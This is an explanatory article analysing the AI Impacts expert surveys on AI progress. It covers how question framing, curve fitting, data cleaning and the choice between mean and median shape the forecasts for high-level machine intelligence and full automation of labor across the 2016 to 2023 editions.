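Part of the gap may come from the curve-fitting. In 2016 the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30% in the fixed-years framing, so at least half of that group would have put the 50% date beyond 40 years, the longest span they were asked about. AI Impacts had to infer those dates from the fitted curves. But the gap also appears in the raw answers. The half of the 2016 respondents who got the other framing gave a median of exactly 40 years for a 50% chance, compared with the fixed-years group's median of 30% for the same span.

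The surveys don't show why this happens. The fixed-probabilities version may nudge doubters towards earlier dates, because it seems to imply that HLMI will eventually become 90% likely. Someone who doubts that can easily write 5% in the fixed-years boxes, but in the other version they must name a year or write "never".

Psychologists had documented the same effect in other forecasts but had not established which framing is more accurate. The team averaged the two for that reason, which is reasonable when no evidence favours either, but the forecast of 2047 depends partly on how they are weighted. Surveys before 2016 mostly used fixed probabilities, so comparisons with them should use only the ESPAI respondents who were given that framing.

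### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The difference between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is much larger.

| Edition | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The wording makes this order stranger, because respondents estimated when HLMI would be "existing", whereas FAOL requires only that suitable machines "could be built", which sounds like the easier condition.

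Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They suggest several possible reasons, some of which can be tested with the existing answers.

**Undisrupted science.** Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that research would continue without major disruption. If the others expected wars or collapses, their dates should be later. But the disruption would have to be extraordinarily likely to explain the whole gap. In 2016 the median probability within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. If the two were really the same event, and the assumption about science were the only difference, then for a typical respondent

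0.01% ≥ (chance of no major disruption within 20 years) × 10%.

The chance of no disruption could then be at most 0.1%, so respondents would have to be almost certain that something would seriously disrupt science within two decades. The 0.01% is a rough figure, but even a median of 1% for FAOL would imply at least a 90% chance of disruption. The missing assumption may add some years to the FAOL forecast, but it can't account for most of the gap.

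Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents considered four specific jobs and named a job they thought would be especially hard to automate. HLMI respondents were not prompted to think of difficult cases. In 2016 the median 50% date was 100 years away for the named job and 90 years away for FAOL, so respondents may well have based their FAOL answer on their answer for that job.

Other answers also suggest that people give later forecasts when they think about something specific. In 2016 the median 50% date for replacing AI researchers was 50 years away, compared with 40 for HLMI, although HLMI includes everything AI researchers do. In 2023 the forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years, compared with 24 for HLMI. The three-year difference could be noise, but one task ought to be feasible no later than all tasks together. This task was also not part of the questions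 about jobs.

This is the most promising explanation, but the surveys can't confirm it, because everyone who estimated a date for FAOL had already answered the questions about occupations. A future edition could easily test it by giving a random half of respondents the FAOL question first, or by asking some people to name the hardest task they can think of before the HLMI question.

When the team tested the questions, some people seemed to include physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. If that caused the gap, respondents should mostly have named manual jobs as the last to become automatable, but in 2023 the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners, many of whom need skilled hands, came third with 56. In 2016 the median respondent also expected machines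 to replace surgeons 20 years sooner than AI researchers.

Respondents may have estimated when employers would replace their workers, despite the instruction to ignore this. But the 2016 medians for a 50% chance were only 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 years for retail salespeople, which would leave little time for whole industries to change. Respondents might still have considered adoption for some jobs, such as those with strict licensing rules, so these answers don't rule out this explanation.

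Some respondents may regard a job as more than a collection of tasks. A manager has to notice what needs doing and take responsibility for the outcome, and a person asked about "every task" might not think of these as tasks. The published forecasts don't show whether this is true, since each respondent estimated a date for HLMI or FAOL but not both. The optional comments on how people interpreted the questions might help, and so would asking the same people whether one milestone could arrive without the other.

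A third estimate, calculated from rates of progress, had a 2023 median of 19 years to human-level ability in the respondent's own area, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The calculation does not account for acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen, so if anything the estimate should be too long. But it only weakly supports the earlier date, because roughly human ability in one research area may be far easier to reach than superiority at every task.

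## Turning answers into one forecast

AI Impacts combined the 2023 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) into a forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. It first cleaned the data, which left answers from 1,714 people. It then fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

### Cleaning the answers

The 2023 survey collected 17,793 answers to timing questions about HLMI, full automation of labor (FAOL), the occupations and the narrow tasks. The 2022 survey collected 5,218. Grace and colleagues list what they removed from each.

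| Reason for removal | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | 568 | 79 |
| Probabilities that fell over time | 555 | 92 |
| Probabilities that added up to 100%, from someone who gave falling ones elsewhere | 117 | 27 |
| No numerical year | 95 | 15 |
| No numerical probability | 21 | 6 |

Assuming that no answer appears in two rows, the team removed 7.6% of the answers in 2023 and 4.2% in 2022.

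HLMI can't be less likely to arrive within 20 years than within 10, but some people gave falling probabilities, such as 60% for 10 years and 30% for 20. Some of them had probably divided 100% between the periods. The same misreading can also produce rising numbers that look valid, such as 10%, 30% and 60%. The team therefore removed answers that added up to 100%, but only if the same person had given falling probabilities in answer to another question.

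That restriction makes sense, because 10%, 30% and 60% can also be a genuine forecast. But the rule doesn't catch people who misread every question and happened to write rising numbers each time. Someone who means 10% for the first ten years and another 30% for the next ten believes there is a 40% chance within 20 years, but the analysis records 30%. Any such answers that remain make the fixed-years forecasts somewhat too late, which may explain a little of the gap between the two framings. The published counts don't show how many of these answers remain.

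The team corrected other answers in which people had typed a calendar year instead of a number of years. It treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a date and subtracted the year of the survey, so "2033" became 10 years in the 2023 survey. A respondent who meant 2,500 years would have been recorded as saying 477, but both are so far away that the change would hardly affect the 50% year.

Others wrote "never" or "infinity". Deleting these answers would have excluded the most sceptical respondents and made the forecast too early, so the team replaced them with a large number. This was 100,000,000 years in 2023 and the highest number of years given by any other respondent in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the size of the number made no difference to their results. This is because of how the curves are averaged.

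### Fitting a curve to three points

Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing give a date for a 50% chance but no probability for the next 20 years, while those in the fixed-years framing give the probability but not the date. To combine their answers, AI Impacts needs a full curve of probability over time for each person. Adamczewski adds that comparing editions also requires curves, because the years in the fixed-years questions are counted from the date of the survey.

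In all three editions, AI Impacts used curves from the *gamma distribution*, a standard family for describing how long it takes until something happens. Two numbers determine each curve, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability density at *t* years from the survey is

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*) / [Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*],

where Γ(*k*), the gamma function, makes the total probability come to 100%. Adding up the density from zero to *t* gives *F*(*t*), the probability that the event has happened by then. Changing the scale stretches or compresses the curve in time. With a shape of 1, the curve rises fastest at the start. With a larger shape, it starts slowly and then steepens.

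For each person, the computer looks for the shape and scale that bring the curve as close as possible to the three points. If the person gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, it minimises the sum of the squared gaps,

[*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁)]² + [*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂)]² + [*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃)]².

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 1 that passes through the middle point gives 15.9% at 5 years and 82.3% at 50, and the squared gaps between the curve and the answers add up to 0.0094. A curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 gives 10.2%, 50.0% and 88.4%, which reduces the sum to 0.0003. These answers happen to fit a gamma curve well, but other people's fit less closely because two adjustable numbers, shape and scale, can't generally match three points.

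Respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers, and some might have objected to them. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the belief that there is a 30% chance machines will never do everything.

The answers also barely constrain the fitted curve when a person gives 0% for all three time spans. In 2023, at least 15% of the people asked about FAOL in the fixed-years framing gave it a 0% chance even within 50 years. Any curve that stays near zero for that long matches their answers, whether it puts FAOL a century or ten thousand years away. This is much less of a problem for HLMI, where the 15th percentile answer was a 10% chance within 40 years.

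### A worked example with three people

Suppose that Dana, Emil and Farah give HLMI a 50% chance within 10, 20 and 160 years respectively, and that a gamma curve with shape 1 fits each of them exactly. Statisticians call this an exponential curve, and its formula is simple. If a person's 50% point is *m* years away, then

*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

The chance that HLMI has still not arrived halves every *m* years. For Dana, that chance is 50% after 10 years, 25% after 20 and 12.5% after 30.

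| Years from the survey | Dana | Emil | Farah | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 4% | 28% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 8% | 44% |
| 24.8 | 82% | 58% | 10% | 50% |
| 40 | 94% | 75% | 16% | 62% |
| 160 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 50% | 83% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% when

[2^(−*t*/10) + 2^(−*t*/20) + 2^(−*t*/160)] / 3 = ½,

which happens after about 24.8 years. By comparison, the median of the three people's own 50% points is 20 years and the mean is 63.3.

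When AI Impacts first averaged the real curves from 2022, the result crossed 50% after 36.6 years.

### Why extreme answers have limited pull

If Farah changes her answer to "never", her probability becomes effectively zero in every relevant year. The average then reaches 50% only when Dana's and Emil's probabilities add up to 150%, which happens after about 29.0 years.

| Farah's 50% point | Averaged curve reaches 50% | Median of the three points | Mean of the three points |
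|---|---|---|---|
| 160 years | 24.8 years | 20 years | 63.3 years |
| 1,000 years | 28.1 years | 20 years | 343.3 years |
| "Never", entered as 100,000,000 years | 29.0 years | 20 years | about 33 million years |

Farah's date has moved by almost 100 million years, but the forecast has moved by only about four. At 24.8 years, she was contributing only 10 of the 150 percentage points needed for a 50% average, so even an answer of "never" could remove no more than those 10. If she had instead thought that HLMI was about to arrive, the average would have reached 50% after 5.6 years. Her answer can therefore only move the forecast between 5.6 and 29.0 years, even though she is a third of the sample. One person among 1,714 can change the average probability for any year by at most 0.06 percentage points.

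A few extreme answers can dominate the mean of the times people gave. Among people given the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean in Adamczewski's tables was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Four people who wrote "never" would be enough to make the mean that high among the 875 in that group. In the averaged curve, the same four people could lower any year's probability by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

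Respondents who say "never" have a large effect on the overall average if there are enough of them. If their share is *q*, the others' average has to reach 50% / (1 − *q*) before the overall average reaches 50%. If a tenth of respondents say "never", the others' average has to reach 56%, and if half do, the overall average never reaches 50%.

Extreme answers also have much more influence on the late part of the curve. With Farah at 160 years, the average takes about 123 years to reach 80%, whereas the average of Dana and Emil alone would reach it in 34. If Farah says "never", the average can't rise above 67%. The protection against extreme answers therefore works best for the 50% year, and a published date for an 80% or 90% chance may depend mostly on how late the most sceptical respondents' answers are.

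### What the confidence band measures

The published charts show a shaded band around the average curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. In their paper on the 2016 edition, Grace and colleagues explain that they calculated it by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample at random from the respondents, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the average curve. They did this 10,000 times, and for each year the band covers the middle 95% of the resulting averages.

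The band measures how much the average might have differed if chance had produced another sample of similar people, not how far apart the respondents' answers are. If 1,714 respondents split evenly, with half giving HLMI a 10% chance by 2040 and half giving it 90%, the average would be 50% and the band would run from about 48% to 52%, even though every respondent's answer would be 40 percentage points from the average. With 461 respondents, the number who answered the HLMI question in 2022, the same split would give a band from about 46% to 54%.

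The band also does not account for errors that would recur in every sample, such as a shortage of industry researchers or question wording that leads people to give later dates.

The charts also show a few dozen random individual curves to give some idea of the disagreement. Adamczewski considers that too informal. He tried replacing the band with one that contained 95% of the individual curves, but it covered almost the whole chart. Bands containing 80% or 70% were still too wide to be of much use, so he settled on a band containing the middle half.

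Respondents also disagreed about less distant milestones. When respondents in 2023 estimated the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople within 20 years, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%. Some of the spread in the combined charts comes from how the questions were framed, so Adamczewski grants that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

### Other ways to draw the curves

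AI Impacts (2024) published Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024. He had to write new software for it because the earlier analysis relied on notebooks whose parts had to run in an undocumented order. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommends the report and points readers to the code, which anyone can use to try other methods. AI Impacts plans to use the code for future editions of the survey.

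Adamczewski first checked how well the gamma curves matched people's answers. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of those he examined were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve passed through two of a person's points and entirely missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent had given a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it more than 99.9%, multiplying the odds by 777.

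He blames the use of squared gaps, which count an error of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. Moving someone from 50% to 45% barely changes their view. Moving them from 99% to 94% makes the chance that the event *doesn't* happen six times as large. He prefers the log loss,

−Σ [*pᵢ* log *F*(*tᵢ*) + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *F*(*tᵢ*))],

which imposes a heavy penalty when a curve is nearly certain of something that the respondent doubted. Refitting the gamma curves this way removed the worst mismatches, but the average curve hardly moved.

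Other families of curves also made little difference. Adamczewski tried the Weibull and generalised gamma distributions, each with both ways of measuring error. He then used "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass through all three points. Their algorithm is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can reproduce the results. He is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but considers their effect on the forecast minimal.

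He doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, since some of the errors in the gamma fits seem to lean in one direction. He tentatively suggests that most of the fits were good enough. It may also help that the worst ones still got the 50% point about right. The gamma distribution is adequate for finding the average, even though it describes many individuals' answers poorly.

### Mean or median

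How the curves are combined matters more. Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers on the forecast, but it also discards some of the information in them. In Adamczewski's example, one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first person lowers their estimate tenfold, to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%.

Some forecasting researchers recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds instead. This gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. Whether this is better depends on whether people who write 0.1% really distinguish it from 1%, and many may not.

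The method fails on these answers. For almost any year, some of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that the computer rounds them to exactly those values, and a single zero can make the combined forecast zero. Adamczewski could get a result only by capping the extreme values. When he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary average of probabilities. He thinks these limits imply a great deal of distrust in extreme answers, since the survey itself asks people for their 10% and 90% dates.

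He chose the median, which for each year is the middle value when all the respondents' probabilities are put in order. One advantage is that taking the median of people's dates for each probability produces the same curve. This works because a person gives at least a 50% chance by 2050 if and only if their 50% date is 2050 or earlier, and the same holds for every other probability and year. In the example with three people, the median curve is Emil's. It reaches 80% after 46 years, while the average curve takes 123.

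Median curves were steeper than average curves for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations. They gave later dates for small probabilities and earlier dates for large ones.

The answers about FAOL show why. For 2040 and 2060, most people's curves give very low probabilities, and a minority of high ones lifts the average well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. Most people are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived by 2500, but the remaining sceptics lower the average. The answers about HLMI show a milder version of the same pattern, without the two clusters.

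When opinion splits like this, neither the average nor the median describes a typical respondent. The average falls between the clusters, where there are few respondents. The median falls inside one cluster or in the gap, and it can change a lot if a few people move from one cluster to the other. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and calls the average used by Grace and colleagues a reasonable option.

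### One date for tasks and occupations

His most consequential change was to combine HLMI and FAOL. Since the two definitions describe nearly the same event, he treated them as two framings of one question and pooled the answers before taking the median. More people answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
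|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated 50% year for FAOL is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The combined forecast reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than the original HLMI date of 2047, and almost all of the difference comes from adding the FAOL answers. Adamczewski reports that his median and flexible curves, applied to each question separately, give 50% years very similar to the original ones. A rough calculation from the table also supports this. In 2051 the original average gives HLMI slightly more than 50% and FAOL 20%, so an equal mixture of the two would be a little above 35%. The mixture would be at 65% in 2110, so it would reach 50% between those years even without the median.

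The median matters most for the 80% year. Adamczewski's curve reaches 80% by 2103, whereas an equal mixture of the original averages would still be at 65% in 2110. His forecast therefore has a surprisingly narrow range, with 55 years between a 20% and an 80% chance, compared with 79 for HLMI alone under the original method, even though his covers two questions that people answered very differently.

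The 50% year depends most on the choice of questions, and the ends of the forecast depend most on the choice between mean and median. The shape of the curves has little effect on either. The combined date would also have been earlier if Adamczewski had simply pooled everyone's answers, because FAOL would then have had 31% of the weight instead of half. Changing the weighting of the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, which he left as it was, would also move the HLMI date by years.

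He wants to combine the questions partly because of how people use the results. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI forecast and one gave both. He argues that if readers will remember only one date, it should draw on both questions. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge two framings that produce very different dates, so they can't object to merging on principle.

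That argument is persuasive if the respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as the same event. If they didn't, 2073 combines forecasts of two different things and may not be a good forecast of either. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence in this step. The combined date is a useful warning that the 2047 forecast depends on which question people quote, but the evidence that 2073 is a better estimate is weak.

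He recommends never reducing the survey to the year when the combined curve reaches 50%. His one-sentence summary is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That conveys the uncertainty in the combined curve but leaves out how much respondents disagreed. His longer summary is better because it adds that a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Even for 2103, the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 100%.

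## The forecasts of 2016 and 2022

The 2016 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). They gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138).

### What researchers expected in 2016

Respondents expected machines to manage many narrow tasks well before either milestone. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

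| Task or occupation | 50% year in the 2016 forecast |
|---|---|
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 2020 |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 |
| Translating as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 |
| Writing a good high-school history essay | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Selling in a shop | 2031 |
| Beating the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 |
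| Writing a bestseller | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |
| Proving new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 |

Respondents' forecast for mathematical research, a very hard task, was only two years earlier than their forecast for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task.

The HLMI date also depended heavily on where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. The groups were small (68 and 64 people), but the 44-year gap is wide enough that a different mix of backgrounds could noticeably move the overall date.

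In the earlier surveys that AI Impacts knew of, the median year for a 50% chance of something like HLMI fell between 2035 and 2050. The comparable median in the 2016 ESPAI was 2057. Grace found the later date surprising after several years of rapid progress in machine learning, though less so given the ESPAI's stricter definition.

### The same questions in 2022

| Forecast | 2016 edition | 2022 edition |
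|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 (9 years away) | 2029 (7 years away) |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 (45 years away) | 2060 (38 years away) |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 (20 years away) | 2050 (28 years away) |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 (122 years away) | 2164 (142 years away) |

The HLMI forecasts come from 259 people in 2016 and 461 in 2022, and the FAOL forecasts from 97 and 202. (The 2016 counts include answers that the team may have removed in cleaning.)

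Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the 2016 forecast for FAOL as 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. The 2138 date is 2016 plus the 122 years in the original results. The 2136 date probably comes from the abstract of the 2018 paper, which rounds 122 years to 120.

The 50% year for HLMI did not change between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the other three dates moved later. The time from the survey to the 50% date for FAOL grew by 20 years. This is weak evidence of growing pessimism, because few people answered in 2016 and because a date more than a century away depends heavily on the curves fitted to the most sceptical answers.

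Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later and three earlier. In the two later editions, respondents also gave later dates than in 2016 for replacing truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, but an earlier date for replacing AI researchers.

### What it means that the date hardly moved

A forecast year should change only if progress is faster or slower than expected, so an unchanged year does not mean that people ignored six years of progress. Someone who expects a tunnel to open in 2061 will still expect that six years later if the digging has gone to plan, even if the engineers have done impressive work. The 50% year for HLMI changed little between 2016 and 2022, as the horizon shrank by about seven years, close to the six that had passed.

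In the opposite pattern, the forecast always stays the same number of years away. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, calls this Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that people always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years in the future. Alexander suggests that people may give such a forecast more to sound reasonable than to make a prediction, since 30 years is soon enough to interest listeners but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. If the 2022 respondents had put HLMI 45 years away, as the 2016 respondents did, their date would have been 2067 instead of 2060.

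Alexander compared the two editions' median dates for the narrow tasks. Over the six years between editions, the date for the typical task moved three years later, halfway between staying the same and remaining the same number of years away. The average delay was about one year, because three tasks moved much closer: proving publishable theorems (29 years), matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (24 years) and writing a bestseller (14 years).

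He also noticed that the 2022 respondents gave future dates for things that AI had already done. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and the three judges who assessed the tasks for Alexander agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone, but the 2022 respondents forecast it for 2027. Some of them may have assumed that the survey would ask only about things AI had not yet done, but many seem to have judged how hard a task sounded without checking the field's progress. If they did the same for HLMI, its forecast date may have stayed steady partly by luck.

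A person can follow Platt's Law and still be consistent. Suppose someone believes that HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, perhaps because it needs a breakthrough that could come at any time. Their curve is the exponential one, and if their 50% point is 45 years away in one year, it will still be 45 years away in every later year until HLMI arrives.

The passage of time also helps to explain why the 10% year for HLMI moved from 2025 to 2029. By the summer of 2022, two-thirds of the nine years to 2025 had gone by without HLMI, and anyone who had thought it might come in those years had to cross them off. Imagine a single forecaster who held the group's 2016 curve, *F*(*t*), and had since learned only that HLMI had not arrived. Their new probability for arrival by year *t* would be

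*G*(*t*) = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(2022)] / [1 − *F*(2022)].

Linear interpolation between the published points gives an *F*(2022) of roughly 7%. The new 10% year is then when the old curve reached about 16%, around 2030, and the new 50% year is when it reached about 53%, around 2064. The actual 2022 forecasts were 2029 and 2060. On this rough calculation, the later 10% year does not imply that respondents became more pessimistic, and the 50% year of 2060 is slightly more optimistic than it looks. However, a group does not revise its opinion the way one person would, and most of the 2022 group were different people. Alexander counted about 45 repeat respondents among some 740.

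### The survey of 2019

Between the two editions, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers from the same two conferences and recontacted the people who had answered in 2016. They published the results, in *Forecasting AI Progress*, only in June 2022, as AI Impacts was collecting answers for its next survey.

For their main sample, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences. Of these, 524 responded, and 289 gave usable answers about machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "human-level" machine intelligence by 2060, close to the ESPAI forecasts of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. However, the milestone was easier than ESPAI's. It required machines to be collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while ESPAI's definition requires every task,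 and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. If respondents took the definitions seriously, they should have expected the easier milestone earlier, so a date of 2060 would suggest that opinion had become more cautious since 2016. Alternatively, respondents may have paid little attention to the exact definition and answered a general question about human-level AI.

Zhang and colleagues compared their forecast of 2060 with a 2016 forecast of 2058 rather than the published 2061, which comes from the same answers. Like AI Impacts, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but instead of averaging the curves, they used the median shape and the median scale to draw one curve for the group. In the earlier example of Dana, Emil and Farah, whose 50% points are 10, 20 and 160 years away, all three shapes are 1 and the median scale is Emil's. The group's 50% point is therefore 20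 years away, compared with 24.8 when the curves are averaged. With real answers, the two medians usually come from different people, so the group's curve need not match anyone's opinion.

The team had planned to use the averaging method but switched because earlier research had found the alternative more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. The choice has little effect on the 50% year but a larger one on the years for small probabilities. Applied to the 2016 answers, the new method puts a 10% chance of HLMI in 2032, seven years later than the original method does. Comparisons between the 2019 survey and an ESPAI edition should therefore use the same method for both dates. Zhang and colleagues did this and found no statistically significant difference between 2016 and 2019.

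### The same people, three years later

Comparing samples of different people can't show whether anyone changed their mind. If a hundred researchers all expect HLMI in 2060 and a hundred newcomers who expect it in 2040 join the field, the next survey will produce an earlier date even though nobody changed their answer. Surveying the same people twice avoids this problem. It also removes much of the noise from individuals disagreeing by decades, because each person is compared only with their own earlier answer. However, it covers only people willing to answer twice, who may not be typical and who have all become more senior in the meantime.

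Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents. They received 84 responses and could match 49 people's HLMI forecasts with their earlier ones. These 49 people saw the original ESPAI definition and the same framing as in 2016. Over three years, their combined 50% year moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, so HLMI went from 46 years away to 57. In the same three years, language models such as BERT appeared and a program beat top players at poker.

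With 49 people, however, the shift was not statistically significant. It also came almost entirely from one framing.

| Framing in both years | People | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities: years to a 50% chance | 27 | 47 years | 40 years |
| Fixed years: chance within 10 years | 22 | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed years: chance within 20 years | 22 | 10% | 4% |
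| Fixed years: chance within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |

The median date given by the 27 people who forecast dates moved from 2063 to 2059, but a test on all their answers found no clear change in either direction (*p* = 0.86). The 22 people who gave probabilities roughly halved them, even though unchanged opinions would have produced slightly higher numbers in the second survey, where "within 40 years" meant by 2059 rather than by 2056. A test on this group alone found a significant change (*p* = 0.03), but it is one of several tests on a very small sample.

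If researchers had generally become more doubtful, both groups should have shown it. The safest reading is that these 49 people's answers show no sharp move towards earlier dates before 2020, and little evidence of a move towards later ones. The 49 were also not representative of the 2016 respondents. Of those who replied again, 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of those who did not reply again, and researchers educated in Asia tend to give earlier dates.

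The 2019 answers about narrow tasks went the other way from the HLMI forecast. The main sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 tasks, even though the new wording asked when somebody would achieve the task and make it public, and not merely when it would be feasible. For writing a bestseller, the date moved from 2059 to 2034. (The 2016 figure is ten years later than the one in the original paper because of the different method, which is a warning about forecasts based on 27 answers.)

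Researchers' forecasts for many tasks moved closer, but their forecasts for HLMI did not. One possible reason is that they don't build their long-range forecast out of shorter ones, in which case progress on essays or computer games would not obviously change it. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between a person's date for HLMI and their dates for the tasks, though each person saw only three tasks, so they could have missed a weak link.

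### How AI Impacts read the result in 2022

When Grace announced the 2022 results that August, she said the forecast had become "about eight years shorter" in six years, comparing a horizon of 45 years with one of 37, based on the preliminary date of 2059. In the later journal paper, Grace and colleagues compared calendar years instead and wrote that the date had moved "only one year earlier". The numbers are almost the same, but her announcement suggests a field that is speeding up, while the paper's wording suggests little change. Six of the eight years had passed between the surveys, and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier, or one year using the final figure.

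The announcement also used only half of the evidence, because AI Impacts had not yet combined the answers about FAOL. It acknowledged this and said its figure was likely to be low as a result. In the final analysis, the forecast based on those answers was for a longer wait than in 2016. A reader who had seen both forecasts in August 2022 would have had little reason to conclude that researchers expected full automation sooner than before.

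Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the language model GPT-3 appeared, and programs that draw pictures from written descriptions, such as DALL-E 2, became far more convincing than the 2016 ones, which produced only small, crude images. In both surveys, most respondents said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, but that majority fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022. The share who said the first half had been faster rose from 10% to 18%.

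One explanation is that the researchers of 2016 had already expected roughly this much progress. Their forecasts for narrow tasks give this some support. Alexander found that by early 2023 they had been too early about six tasks and too late about six others. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave them a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the 2016 respondents did slightly better than always answering 50%. Levermore's method probably understated their accuracy because he often rounded their probabilities down. He also had to judge for himself whether AI had met some of the milestones. He cautions that accuracy about the next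 few years may be weak evidence of accuracy about HLMI.

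## The shift between 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts closed the 2022 survey on 3 August 2022 and began the next one on 5 October 2023. In those fourteen months, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. The 50% year for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier.

| Forecast | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | Change in date |
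|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 (7 years away) | 2027 (4 years away) | 2 years earlier |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 (38 years away) | 2047 (24 years away) | 13 years earlier |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2050 (28 years away) | 2037 (14 years away) | 13 years earlier |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 (142 years away) | 2116 (93 years away) | 48 years earlier |

In 2022, the combined forecast for HLMI was 2060, which was 38 years away. In 2023, the forecast was 24 years away, and the passage of time accounts for only about one year of that 14-year drop. The half of the 2023 sample given the fixed-years framing was more cautious, but its combined horizon was still 34 years. Grace and colleagues point out that this is shorter than the 2022 forecast for both framings together.

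The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 to 2027. That is still later than the 2025 given in 2016, although the 50% year is 14 years earlier than it was then. For FAOL, the 10% year returned almost exactly to its 2016 value of 2036.

### Testing the difference

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares the trimmed means of two groups, to check whether the change was larger than sampling noise. A trimmed mean is an average that leaves out a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers. A setting of 20% removes the lowest 20% and the highest 20%, according to MedCalc's *Trimmed means*. This is the default in a package for the statistical software R, according to R Documentation's *Independent samples t-tests on robust location measures including effect sizes*. Grace and colleagues don't state their setting, but they worked in R and probably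 used the default.

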